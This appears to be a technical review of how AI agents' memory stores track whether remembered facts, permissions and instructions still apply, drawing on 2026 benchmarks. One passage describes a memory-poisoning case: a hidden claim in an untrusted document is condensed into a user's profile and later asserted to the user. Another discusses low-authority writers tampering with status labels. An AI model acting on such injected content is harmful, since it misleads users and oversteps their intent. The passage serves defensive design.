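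*SafeCommit* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent may act only if the action is safe in every state of the world that the agent considers plausible. Otherwise, the agent gathers evidence about the states in which the action would be unsafe, or chooses a more cautious option. The agent doesn't have to quantify harm, but the guarantee of safety doesn't hold if the true state isn't among those it considers plausible.

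This kind of weighing works better for addresses and stock levels than for permissions, because the harm from an unauthorized action usually falls on someone else, who never agreed to let the agent estimate it. If a service can confirm a permission as part of the action, checking takes so little effort that the agent should do it every time. Checking is harder when only a person knows whether the permission is still current. If the manager withdraws approvals by phone, no service can detect the change, so the agent has to interrupt the manager before each deployment or accept the risk that the approval has been withdrawn.

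## Which metadata would settle whether an item still applies?

Checking a remembered item before acting helps only if the store has information that shows whether the item still applies. A service that stores only the sentence "The manager approved the deployment" can confirm the wording, but not that the approval is current. For that, it needs metadata, or information about the item itself. Seven fields would settle most of the cases in the release example: the item's source and authority rank, when it held and when someone recorded it, when it ends, its scope, its status, its links to other items, and the evidence for it.

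### Source and time

Recording who said something and their rank settles cases like the contractor's comment that the database freeze can be ignored. The same comment from the database team would have ended the freeze. Rank has to be recorded separately for each subject, because the lead engineer may overrule the database team on logging libraries but not on the database.

Each item needs two times, one for when the fact held and one for when it was recorded. Database specialists call a database that keeps both "bitemporal". Suppose the lead engineer replaces the logging library on Thursday, and on Friday a colleague types up notes from Tuesday's meeting, which name the old library. The notes are the newest entry but describe an older state, so an agent that goes by the recording time will pick the wrong library.

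The recording time is still needed to judge what an agent could have known. If the manager withdrew an approval by phone at 9 a.m., the agent deployed at 10, and someone logged the call at 11, the deployment was unauthorized, but the agent could not have learned that from the record.

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) measured how much knowing the order of updates helps a model. They mixed reports of an object's moves with reports about four other objects, retrieved the ten most relevant reports, and asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, where the object was.

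| What the model read | Correct after 2 moves | Correct after 8 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sorted by relevance | 72.9% | 25.0% |
| The same, each with its arrival number | 97.9% | 64.3% |
| The object's own reports in order of arrival | 100% | 94.3% |
| One current value, updated with each report | 100% | 100% |

The search nearly always found all of the object's moves, so missing information doesn't explain the errors. Dates didn't lead models to check the right source in Nakayashiki's experiment, but in this test order labels clearly helped a model choose between versions it already had. Sorting the reports helped even more. All these updates arrived in the order they happened, so the test doesn't cover late entries like the meeting notes.

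### End, scope and status

Without an end date, an agent can't tell on Monday whether last week's freeze is over. If the freeze ends with an event, such as a backup finishing, the end-date field should also include where to look for that event.

An item's end is easiest to record when someone sets it in advance. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes an example. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must propose precise limits before it books a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed them, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

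Scope matters when two items are both current but seem to conflict. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, calls this a conditional conflict because each item is valid under different conditions. In another of Clubic's examples, a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user then asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask once for confirmation before placing the order. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask. The instruction is current in both cases, but its purpose covers only the fondant.

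Status is necessary when an item's wording doesn't show what kind of commitment it is. "We'll use the second library for this release" could be a decision or a proposal, even if the agent knows that the lead engineer wrote it on Thursday. Software teams record status in architecture decision records, short documents that each explain one design choice. In the format software engineer Michael Nygard described in 2011, a record starts as "proposed" and becomes "accepted" once the team agrees. If the team later changes or reverses the decision, it marks the record "deprecated" or "superseded" and adds a reference to the replacement. The team keeps the old record, so anyone can still find out why the code calls the first library.

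These records suit decisions that a team makes rarely and deliberately. The basic format has no field for an end date or an authority rank, and somebody has to remember to update the status.

Status can also show whether information is outdated or was never right. In Qin and Lu's example, a runner's best five-kilometer time improves from 27:12 to 25:50. Their memory system marks the old time "superseded", so it remains the right answer to a question about the runner's previous best. If 27:12 had been a typing error, the system would mark it "contradicted", meaning it was wrong for any date.

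### Links and evidence

Suppose a client's budget is $30,000, a later message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the client says that the $50,000 figure was a mistake. To restore the right amount, the agent has to know which figure the mistaken one replaced. That figure is gone if the memory overwrites old values. Even if the memory keeps every figure, it might contain several older budgets, and without a link from each figure to the one it replaced, the agent couldn't tell which to restore.

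Qin and Lu tested such retractions in 140 cases. Their memory links each value to the one it replaced, and it recovered the earlier value every time it had recorded the mistaken update. It never recovered the earlier value when they made it delete replaced values. A model that searched the raw reports got 97.9 percent right immediately after the mistake and 92.0 percent after 32 unrelated events, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the old value, and the link adds a little more.

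A system can create these links only if it recognizes that two items concern the same thing. Even with a larger model extracting facts from ordinary chats, Qin and Lu's system filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 separate headings, so few updates can have reached the entry they were meant to replace. A consistent name for the subject is therefore as important as any of the seven fields.

A record of the evidence for each statement settles cases in which the newest one is false. Tao and colleagues include conflicts in which a later remark contradicts a stable fact and shouldn't overwrite it. Suppose a user's profile gives her birth year as 1988, and she later types 1998. Both years come from her, so ranking the sources doesn't help, and choosing the newer one gives the wrong year. A note that the first came from her passport would settle it.

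Several records can rest on the same evidence, as when an agent copies a user's message into a calendar entry. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose tracing each record to its sources. Two records count as independent only if each leads to at least one source that the system's policy recognizes and they share no such source.

### One complete record

This is how the database freeze might look on Monday, November 16, with every field filled in:

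| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject and content | Production database: make no changes |
| Source and rank | Database team, rank 2 on database matters |
| Held from | Tuesday, November 10, 2:00 p.m. |
| Recorded | Tuesday, November 10, 2:20 p.m. |
| End | Friday, November 13, midnight, unless the team extends it |
| Scope | All staff and agents; production only, not the test environment |
| Status | Expired, as of a check on Monday at 9:00 a.m. |
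| Links | Suspended on Wednesday night for one security fix; no replacement |
| Evidence | The team's announcement; its calendar on Monday, which shows no extension |

The status needs a date because "in force" would have become false at midnight on Friday without anyone editing the record. The exception for the security fix is linked to the freeze rather than replacing it, so the freeze was still on record when the exception ran out. If nobody had checked for an extension on Monday, the correct status would be "unresolved".

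### What a search loses by ignoring order and rank

Complete records can still mislead an agent if the search that selects them ignores these fields. Guo and Guo proved how often such a search must cause errors in certain histories of their access log.

The histories concern one permission, which changes *m* times. It starts with a grant, then withdrawals and reconfirmations alternate until a final reconfirmation. A twin history swaps the last two events, so the right answer changes from "approve" to "deny". The memory keeps *b* lines and selects them without regard to order. This covers keyword search, similarity search and importance scores that a model gives to one line at a time. Averaged over the two histories, the error rate is at least

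1/2 − *b*/(*m* − 1)

Suppose the memory keeps 5 lines and the permission has changed 41 times, with a first grant followed by 20 withdrawals and 20 reconfirmations. A search that ignores order is no more likely to keep the last withdrawal than any other withdrawal, or the last reconfirmation than any other reconfirmation. The chance that the 5 lines include either of these two deciding events is at most 5/20, or 25 percent. In the remaining cases, at least 75 percent of the total, the two histories produce the same selection and the reader can only guess. Half of those guesses will be wrong, so the overall error rate is at least 37.5 percent.

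This error occurs because the search misses the deciding lines, so the search itself has to use the dates. Using a better model or showing it the date of each selected line can't reduce the error.

The proof assumes that all events have the same rank, none expires, no group membership or change window affects the answer, and the wording gives no clue to the order. The result also matters only for items that change often. With 5 lines and 11 changes, the bound is zero, and most permissions change far fewer than 11 times.

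Using dates but not rank can also fail. Suppose a memory keeps the latest five lines about a permission. The security office withdraws the permission, then the lower-ranking operations console issues five grants, none of which can take effect. The memory now contains only those five grants. If the security office had granted the permission instead, the memory would contain the same five lines, so any reader will be wrong half the time on average. This assumes that the security office's decision is still in force when the question is asked and that nothing else determines the answer.

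If no grant ever expires, choosing the latest of the highest-ranked events fixes both problems. One line per permission is then enough.

This rule fails when grants can expire. In the earlier example, the security office's grant ran until event 10, and the console's open-ended grant counted only if it was issued after that. Sorting by rank and then by date puts the expired grant first, regardless of when the console issued its own. Discarding expired grants before sorting leaves only the console's grant, which then looks valid even if it was issued too early to count.

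Guo and Guo suspect that no fixed score for single events can handle both expiry and several source ranks, but they have shown this only for the two most natural scores. If all sources have the same rank, keeping the latest event and checking whether it has expired is enough.

Guo and Guo proved that a reader who applies the policy correctly can answer every question if the system keeps the last event that took effect for each permission, group membership and change window. But whether an event took effect depends on what was in force when it arrived, so the system has to work that out when the event arrives or replay the history later.

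### Which instruction wins?

OpenAI ranks instructions to its models in much the same way. In a 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules ranked first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, default guidelines and, last, untrusted text such as a web page. Within a level, explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones, and later instructions over earlier ones.

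OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on October 29, 2026. It updates the chain of command, which explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. So a user's later instruction very likely still replaces their earlier one, but it can't lift a developer's restriction.

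Mowshowitz also notes that, under the document, users can override user-level principles only explicitly, while context alone can be enough to set aside a guideline. It would therefore help to record, for each remembered instruction, who may change it and whether they must do so explicitly. The new version also has several pages on using conversations and memories, which, in Mowshowitz's summary, shouldn't override the details of what the user is currently asking for.

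Ranking instructions by level and then by time leaves it unclear which one applies after a restriction expires. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to answer only in English until Friday, and on Thursday a user asks it to always answer in French. Under Guo and Guo's rule, the user's request had no effect when it arrived, so it still has none on Monday, but most users would expect French by then. Even complete metadata can't settle which language to use unless the policy also specifies whether a blocked instruction takes effect once the restriction ends.

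### Why a genuine source isn't enough

Developers may be tempted to treat a well-sourced record as a valid one. TRACE, which Xiong and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps these judgments apart. When an agent returns to a team after an absence, each of its old records has to pass four tests:

- **Authorization:** this agent, in its current role, may use the record.
- **Time:** the record's period of validity covers the present, and nothing has replaced it.
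- **Applicability:** the record suits the current task.
- **Provenance:** the record leads back to a documented source.

Suppose the agent left with an itinerary and the team has since changed hotels. The itinerary passes the provenance test because its source is genuine, but it is out of date. A teammate's unconfirmed remark about the new hotel might be current and still fail the provenance test. Xiong and colleagues also point out that an item can pass the provenance test even if its source was wrong.

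A test of TRACE with three models used old information that was still valid in half the cases and stale in the other half. TRACE made 92.6 to 98.3 percent of the valid information available and rejected 98.4 to 99.5 percent of the stale information. An agent that started again with an empty memory rejected all the stale information but also lost everything valid.

TRACE gave no consistent advantage on another benchmark, where the updates identified what they replaced. A simpler system scored one to two points higher on keeping valid facts and forgetting outdated ones. When the replacements are already recorded, an ordinary memory store may be good enough.

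He and Yu go further in separating what each check establishes:

| Question about a record | What a "yes" doesn't establish |
|---|---|
| Has the store accepted it? | That it is true or still valid |
| Did the named source write it? | That the source was honest or accurate |
| Does its evidence meet the policy? | That the evidence is complete or free of error |
| May this person see it? | That it is public |

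In one example, an agent reads an untrusted document containing a hidden claim that the user prefers to share data publicly. The agent's memory condenses this claim into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent tells the user that they had asked for the information to be public.

In 19 of the 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote, the agent should not make a claim without qualification. A rule that used only source labels allowed the unqualified claim in 18 of those 19. Their full set of checks blocked all 19 and still allowed the five well-supported claims. The cases test whether a program follows its own rules and involve no language model, so the result doesn't show how often real agents make unqualified claims that they shouldn't. It does illustrate that source labels alone can miss most of these claims.

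A record of what influenced an action also doesn't establish what justified it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A log showing that the agent read an approval before deploying therefore doesn't prove that the approval justified the deployment.

### When the answer has to be "unresolved"

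Complete metadata doesn't always settle whether an item still applies. Two colleagues of equal rank might name different rooms for the same meeting, in messages sent at nearly the same time. A store whose only statuses are "current" and "superseded" forces a choice between the two rooms.

Qin and Lu tested an alternative with 140 such conflicts. In each, two reports gave different locations for an object, with nothing to favor either. Eight unrelated events followed, and then a final check revealed which report was right. Their system's "contest" operation keeps both values and marks them as disputed, and its "resolve" operation settles the dispute when evidence arrives.

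Before the final check, the system flagged the conflict every time, and after it, the system answered 97.9 percent of questions correctly. A model given the raw reports flagged the conflict in 96.4 percent of cases, but after the check it often failed to apply the evidence that resolved the conflict and answered only 57.1 percent of questions correctly.

Graphiti, a memory system that records when each item is valid and settles conflicts by timestamp, kept both reports as valid in only 10.7 percent of cases. It scored 39.3 percent after the check. This suggests that time fields can't replace an explicit "unresolved" status. However, all of these systems ran on the same small model, and Graphiti did much better with a larger model on a different test. A current model would probably also make better use of the raw reports.

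In Qin and Lu's test, decisive evidence always arrived eventually. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (August 2026) examines conflicts that remain unresolved. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant memories. Two other models graded the responses out of 20.

| Type of conflict | Average score, first grader | Average score, second grader |
|---|---|---|
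| Preference depends on context (193 cases) | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Sources disagree (227 cases) | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Habit keeps changing (121 cases) | 10.8 | 10.1 |

The models were better at recognizing conflicts than at acting on them. On questions about changing habits, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the memories faithfully but only about 0.7 for asking a useful question. A model could report that a user had started and dropped a sleep schedule several times and still recommend a fixed schedule.

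Simple rules don't solve this, because choosing the latest habit, the most common preference or a preferred source always produces a definite answer, even when the evidence doesn't support one. In 28 percent of the cases about preferences, the vote for the most common preference was tied.

The study's own method has the model choose one of six responses: commit to an answer, make it conditional, ask the user, verify it, defer the decision, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. The method made recommendations fit the evidence better for all three models tested with it, though Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the relevant information than it did without the method.

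An agent can respond this way only if its memory preserves the conflict. Of four memory systems in the study, the best kept the complete conflict in 91.7 percent of cases and the worst in 46.2 percent. If a system keeps only one of two contradictory claims, that claim looks settled to the agent. An unresolved record should therefore contain both values, their sources, and what would settle the question or who could answer it. For the meeting, that might be the name of the person who booked the room.

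### Who may write the labels?

Metadata protects an item only if changing the metadata takes as much authority as changing the item. If a contractor can't lift the freeze but can edit its status to "withdrawn", the rank field doesn't protect the freeze. A message also shouldn't be able to set its own rank by claiming to come from the database team. OpenAI warns that if a model treats an untrusted instruction as authoritative, it may violate policies or act against the developer's or user's intent.

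He and Yu's rules also allow an agent's guess to lead to a new record marked as a hypothesis, but never to one marked as an observed event, however often the agent retrieves or summarizes the guess. An authenticated message from a user shows that the user made a statement, so the system may record the statement as a report but not as something the agent observed.

In the release example, the agent could then freely revise its assumption about traffic. If it had reason to doubt the freeze, it could mark the freeze "unresolved", since that would only prompt a question to the database team. It could mark the freeze "withdrawn" only after a message from that team.

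Such rules need protection against tampering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording how a trace of an agent's work was produced and how well it is protected from later changes. They found that few of the systems they reviewed had a documented way to detect tampering.

Honest labeling mistakes can also do lasting damage, and some last much longer than others. Guo and Guo simulated a program that misses 10 percent of events and confuses grants with withdrawals 5 percent of the time. When all sources had the same rank, the final answer was wrong 13.6 percent of the time, whether there were 3 events or 33, because each new event replaced the effects of earlier mistakes.

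They then added several ranks and had the program assign the wrong rank to 6 percent of events. In these histories, a top-ranking office made the deciding entry, and lower-ranking offices later made entries that should have had no effect.

| Later entries that should have no effect | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 32 | 70% |

With every later entry, the program may rank a low-ranking source too high. Once that happens, no genuine low-ranking entry can correct the mistake. The simulation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing expires, but it suggests that agents need more protection against wrong ranks than against an occasional missed event.

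A wrong end date can also cause errors after that date has passed. Suppose the security office's grant ends at time 10 but is labeled as ending at 20, and the operations console issues an open-ended grant at time 15. Between times 10 and 15, the system allows access that nobody has authorized. At time 15 it rejects the console's grant, because it still treats the security office's higher-ranking grant as valid. From time 20 until someone issues a new grant, it refuses access that the service should have.

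## Should the model or the surrounding program keep track of status?

Status labels are useful only if something keeps them up to date. Suppose the database team's exception for one security fix runs out at midnight on Wednesday. A developer could give the agent the right status for Thursday morning in three ways:

- **Reading everything:** the program stores every message, and the model works out what is in force when it needs to know.
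- **Model-kept notes:** the model writes its own list of what is in force and revises it as messages arrive.
- **Parsing plus rules:** the model turns each message into a structured record, such as "exception, database team, until midnight", and ordinary program code updates the status.

Small models that read the whole access log do no better than chance by the time the log reaches 256 events. Guo and Guo tested the other two arrangements on the same kind of log.

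### Notes that lose what looks inactive

In the first setup, Qwen2.5-14B kept a ledger of the current state. Every 16 events, the model received its previous ledger and the new lines, then wrote a new ledger of at most 256 tokens. Its input didn't show which permission the question would be about.

When the model answered from its own ledger, its balanced accuracy was 0.66 after 32 events and 0.50, the same as guessing, after 256. The final ledgers averaged 171 tokens, but only 8 of the 80 included the permission in question. The model had dropped items it classified as inactive, and it no longer had the original lines to restore them from. An agent that dropped the suspended freeze on Wednesday night would likewise have nothing to restore it from on Thursday.

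The full state needed about 500 tokens by the end, so some loss was unavoidable. But the ledger did no better in a simpler test where the state took only 83 tokens: the model scored 0.51 using its own ledger and 0.98 using the correct state. The prompt told the model to drop superseded facts, which may have encouraged it to drop too much.

This matters because agents often keep their own notes, for example with Anthropic's memory tool. Guo and Guo tested only two 14-billion-parameter models at keeping notes, and the best current models would probably do much better.

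### Reading one line at a time

When the same model read one line at a time and recorded the event type, source, service, resource, group and any expiry, it got every field right in 35,743 of 35,744 lines. A program then applied the access policy to these records in order and gave a reader model the resulting list of what was in force.

| What the reader received after 256 events | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
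|---|---|---|---|
| A ledger kept by the same model | 0.50 | 0.60 | – |
| The full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| The state from parsed lines and a fixed rule | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| The correct state | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Most of the remaining errors came from the reader. When the program also made the final decision, it scored 0.98. A service that enforces a known access policy therefore has little reason to let a language model make that decision.

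Guo and Guo gave the models the same structured records but had them update the table themselves, to test whether the records or the program made the difference. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.59 and phi-4 scored 0.58. In another version, the program kept the table, and the model could overwrite entries but not delete them. Qwen2.5-14B rose to about 0.70, but phi-4 reached only 0.53 to 0.61. So part of the failure comes from deleting entries, and much of the rest comes from working out the new entries incorrectly.

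Parsing also stayed accurate when phi-4 reworded the log. Qwen2.5-14B read 97.9 percent of the reworded lines correctly, and most of its errors occurred because the rewording had changed a name, for example from "svc_heron" to "Heron".

Much smaller models made many more mistakes, but they often repeated the same ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters read 76 percent of the lines correctly. Adding a table of corrections, built from the model's errors on a separate set of lines, reduced the program's error rate after 256 events from 33 to 9 percent.

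Parsing every line uses more tokens than it saves when there are few questions. For a log of 256 events, parsing takes about 117,000 tokens, or 12,000 if the provider caches the instructions that every call shares. Answering each question then requires reading 740 tokens of finished state, instead of about 7,000 tokens of log. Parsing uses fewer tokens overall after about 19 questions, or about 2 with caching.

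### Someone has to write the rule

In this comparison, people had written the rule. Guo and Guo also asked models to write it as code from the policy text. None of the six programs by Qwen2.5-14B and phi-4 was usable. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specializes in code, wrote 16 programs, the best of which scored 0.80 at 256 events. A clearer description of reconfirmations raised the score to 0.93, but the chosen program still performed at chance when the sources had different ranks.

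Claude Opus 5.5 handled ranks correctly and listed 19 points that the policy's five short rules left open. Only its reading of "reconfirmation" led to wrong answers. With that reading changed, its program agreed with the benchmark on all 2,000 test histories. So a strong model can write the rule, but a person still has to check how it settled the open points. An office's unwritten customs would leave many more points open.

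The messages also have to fit the program's categories. Every event in the access log is of a known type, and no line refers to another. But a parser can't interpret a manager's message like "same as last time, but only for staging" without the earlier message. Guo and Guo point out that the parser would drop an event of an unknown type, which is unsafe because if that event withdrew an approval, the program would keep treating the approval as valid.

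### Model judgment with enforced labels

No policy specifies what a broken leg means for someone's commute, so a program can't settle such cases with a fixed rule. CUPMem, the memory system from STALE's designers, divides the work differently. As Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, describe it, a model extracts possible changes from each new chat and looks for older memories they could affect, including memories about other subjects. It then makes one of four decisions about each older memory:

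- **Keep:** the memory is still current.
- **Stale:** the memory no longer applies and becomes history.
- **Replace:** a new value takes its place.
- **Unknown:** the old value is unsafe to rely on, but no new value is established.

The program stores these decisions and enforces them when a question arrives. It gives the answering model only active memories as current facts. If the user's means of commuting is marked unknown, the model can't fall back on the earlier memory of cycling.

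GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0 percent on STALE with CUPMem and 8.7 percent with a shortened history. Four of the five existing memory systems did no better than the model alone. The largest gain was on loaded questions, where the pass rate rose from zero to 78 percent for same-attribute changes and to 75 percent for propagated changes.

CUPMem did worse on requests for help, passing 32 percent for same-attribute changes and 43 percent for propagated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did better on both by reading the history directly. A label can stop an answer from relying on an outdated fact, but the answer also has to include the new fact where it is relevant.

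The same team built the system and the benchmark, which is a reason for caution. Chao and colleagues fixed CUPMem's categories before the evaluation and kept them separate from the categories used to generate the test cases, but they knew what kinds of conflict the test would contain. The StateGraph study's reimplementation of CUPMem used a different model and scored only 51.7 percent, so 68 percent may be more than other developers should expect.

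*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies rules first to conflicting claims and uses a model only when the rules don't settle the conflict. In its version for software projects, a claim backed by code beats a note written by a person. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer claim wins. A new claim with weaker evidence stays in memory, marked "contested".

In a test on 75 questions whose sources disagreed, the general design with Qwen3-Max answered 97 percent correctly, compared with 63 percent for a single agent that read all the evidence. Removing either the rule-based checks or the model's judgments lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. The test was small, but it suggests that the two parts catch different errors.

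A program can also check a model's proposed changes before storing them. In *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), each proposed value has to cite a passage, and the program accepts the value only if all its words appear in that passage in the same order. The check accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 that the researchers had altered by adding a negation, replacing words or changing the word order.

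However, the rule as defined would accept a value that omits a word from the source. If the source read "not 30 days", the value "30 days" would pass, and so would "allergic to peanuts" if the source read "deathly allergic to peanuts". The system keeps old versions, so a developer who notices such an error can restore the previous state.

### An old version beside the new one

The simplest rule for a program is to sort memories by date. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested how well this works on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for or who led an organization. Wikidata, a public database, provided the labels for which facts were current. The statements entered the memory in chronological order, and each question asked for the current value without naming it. One example is the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later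 for TotalEnergies.

Murshed tuned the methods on some of the facts and tested them on the other 468. A search by similarity of meaning returned an outdated statement first for 53 percent of the questions. Both statements about Sagan name him and a team, so neither matches "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" better than the other.

Sorting the two best matches by date put a current statement first for 92.5 percent of the questions. But the old statement was usually still among the top five results, and the model that answered received all five. The last two memory systems in the table both identify the subject of the question and put the newest version first, but only one of them removes the older versions.

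| Memory | Current version first | Old and new both in top five | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| The same, with the top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Recognizes the subject, keeps old versions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Recognizes the subject, removes old versions | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

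The last two memories returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so the difference in the answers must come from the other four results. That difference was 65.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-14B and 29.5 for GLM-4.6. A developer who checked only whether the search ranked the current fact first would have rated the two memories equal.

Sorting by date even made Qwen2.5-14B less accurate. Sorting helped when Murshed presented the same statements in reverse, so the order of the results seems to matter. The model couldn't see any dates in these tests, so it had no sound way to choose between "Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Sagan rides for TotalEnergies".

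When Murshed added the year to each statement, the gap between the last two memories disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. Showing reliable dates can therefore work almost as well as removing old versions, but it may not be enough for every model. In the four-statement experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B often followed the outdated statement even though the numbering showed which was newer.

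In StaleBench, the latest statement is always right, so the test leaves out retractions, temporary exceptions and sources of different rank. These are the cases where removing old versions does harm.

### Are two statements about the same fact?

To replace an old statement, a program first has to find it. This is easy when the old and new statements contain the same full name, but real messages often use a full name such as "Marcelo Ebrard" once and then just "Ebrard". Murshed measured what happens when every later mention uses a short form.

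| How the program matches statements | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar meaning | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Complete list of short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Similar spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |

Exact matching fails because the program stores "Ebrard" separately from "Marcelo Ebrard" and keeps both versions. Matching by similar meaning, which many memory systems use, also depends heavily on the repeated name.

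Even perfect matching leaves errors, because the system still has to find the right statement to answer a question. A search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss a stored sentence that contains only "Ebrard". The last method applies the same spelling comparison to the question, which fixes many of these misses without a list of short forms. But it needs a list of everyone's full names, and the questions in this test always used the full name.

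These short forms are still easier to handle than ordinary conversation. The engineers in the release example might choose a logging library by name and replace it two days later by writing "let's go with the other one". A program can't connect those messages by comparing their spelling. It also has to recognize that both concern the library for this release, since the same library might still be used elsewhere.

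If the program fails to match the old and new versions of a fact, it treats both as current, a problem that Qin and Lu's system had with ordinary chats. If it makes a false match, a new fact overwrites an unrelated one. Rules can't correct either mistake, because they operate on whatever the matching step produces. The access log avoids most of these mistakes by giving every service and resource a fixed name.

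### Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem

Developers can already install memory systems that try to handle replaced facts. Murshed tested three of them on 150 facts with full names. Qwen2.5-14B managed the memory and answered the questions, without seeing dates.

| System | What happens to a replaced fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search alone | Stays with the new one | 57.3% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | A model chooses whether to update it | 72.0% |
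| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | Usually stays with the new one | 62.7% |
| Graphiti as installed | Gets a mark as invalid, which the search ignores | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Gets a mark as invalid and ranks lower | 89.3% |
| LangMem | A model updates it in place | 83.3% |
| Perfect matching and replacement | The program overwrites it | 100.0% |

The older version of Mem0 compares each new fact with the stored ones and has a model decide whether to add it or update an existing memory. Some updates changed a memory's label but left the old text, so outdated content looked current. The newer version omits this decision step. Neither version returns the dates when a memory was valid, so a developer can't solve the problem by showing those dates to the answering model.

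Mem0 also did poorly on the access log. In Guo and Guo's test, version 2.2.1 rarely merged or deleted anything, and its store grew to 386 memories after 256 events. Readers that used its search results scored 0.46 and 0.55.

Graphiti correctly marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 replacements, but its standard search doesn't use those marks. Putting valid facts first raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points without changing what was stored. A status field therefore helps only if the search or the answering model uses it.

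LangMem's results depended on the model that managed the memory. When GLM-4.6 managed it, LangMem combined old and new values into short histories, and correct answers fell to 61.3 percent. Such histories make questions about the present harder to answer, though they would suit questions about the past.

Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model checks the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, 98 percent of the answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method sometimes deleted facts about people or organizations that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13 percent of the facts, the search then found no version. These are small tests of particular versions, and the developers may have fixed some of the problems since.

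### A full history to fall back on

The risk of wrong deletions is a good reason to keep the original messages. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tests a simple way to do this. Its system, GrepMem, uses compaction but also saves every message and tool output in a plain text file. The agent can search the file for words or patterns when it needs a detail that the summary left out.

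Qwen3.5-9B was trained to use the system with a context window of about 33,000 tokens, then given streams of up to 968,000 tokens. It received the questions only after reading the whole stream.

| Memory | Looking up exact values | Finding and counting log entries | Questions about recorded agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 45.2% |
| Summaries plus searchable history | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.1% |

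Searchable history helps a lot when the answer is an exact detail that a summary would drop. In the last column, where many questions concern causes or changes of state, it made almost no difference and used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that summaries can preserve much of the information needed to answer these questions. But with either method, fewer than half of the answers were correct, so finding the original text wasn't enough to answer the rest.

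A word search can also find the manager's approval but miss the message that cancelled it. The agent can use the full history to correct a wrong status, but only if it has some reason to suspect the status is wrong.

A search guided by the policy can do better. Guo and Guo kept the whole access log and, for each question, selected every line that could affect the answer: those about the service's permission for that resource, its group memberships, the groups' access to the resource, and any change window. This left about three lines per question, and replaying them always gave the right answer.

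After 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.78 and phi-4 scored 0.89 when given these lines, about the same as when given the state that the program had built. So the program doesn't have to maintain a separate status list if it can keep the full log and select the lines that matter. But its selection rule has to encode what each answer depends on, which requires nearly as much knowledge of the policy as updating the status does.

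Stronger models further weaken the case for a separate list. At 256 events, well within its operational horizon, gpt-oss-120b did almost as well from the full log as from the parsed state. In Reddy and Challaram's tests, a model that had listed the candidates picked the newest as well as a program did. For a short history with few questions, having a strong model read everything may be the simplest and cheapest option.

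A permission check is different because even rare errors can be serious, and someone may later need to know why the agent was allowed to act. A program applies the same rule every time and can record which event decided the result. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that program code make every consequential decision about an agent's memory and the model never judge whether its own memory is healthy or relevant. That is sensible for permissions with known rules, but a remark about a broken leg requires judgment that this approach would leave out.

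### Who looks up the status?

An accurate record doesn't help an agent that never reads it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports that, in a small set of tests, coding agents almost never used memory tools on their own, even when the store already contained useful facts. When the surrounding program inserted the facts at the relevant moment, all ten planted facts reached the agent through 138 compactions, even though the final summary contained none of them.

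This resembles the result for pinned rules, except that the program supplies each item when the task calls for it instead of keeping everything in view. For the release, it could show the current freeze and its end date whenever the agent prepares a database command. The agent would then see the status without having to suspect a change. The program still has to recognize which commands affect the database, and it could miss one that does so indirectly.
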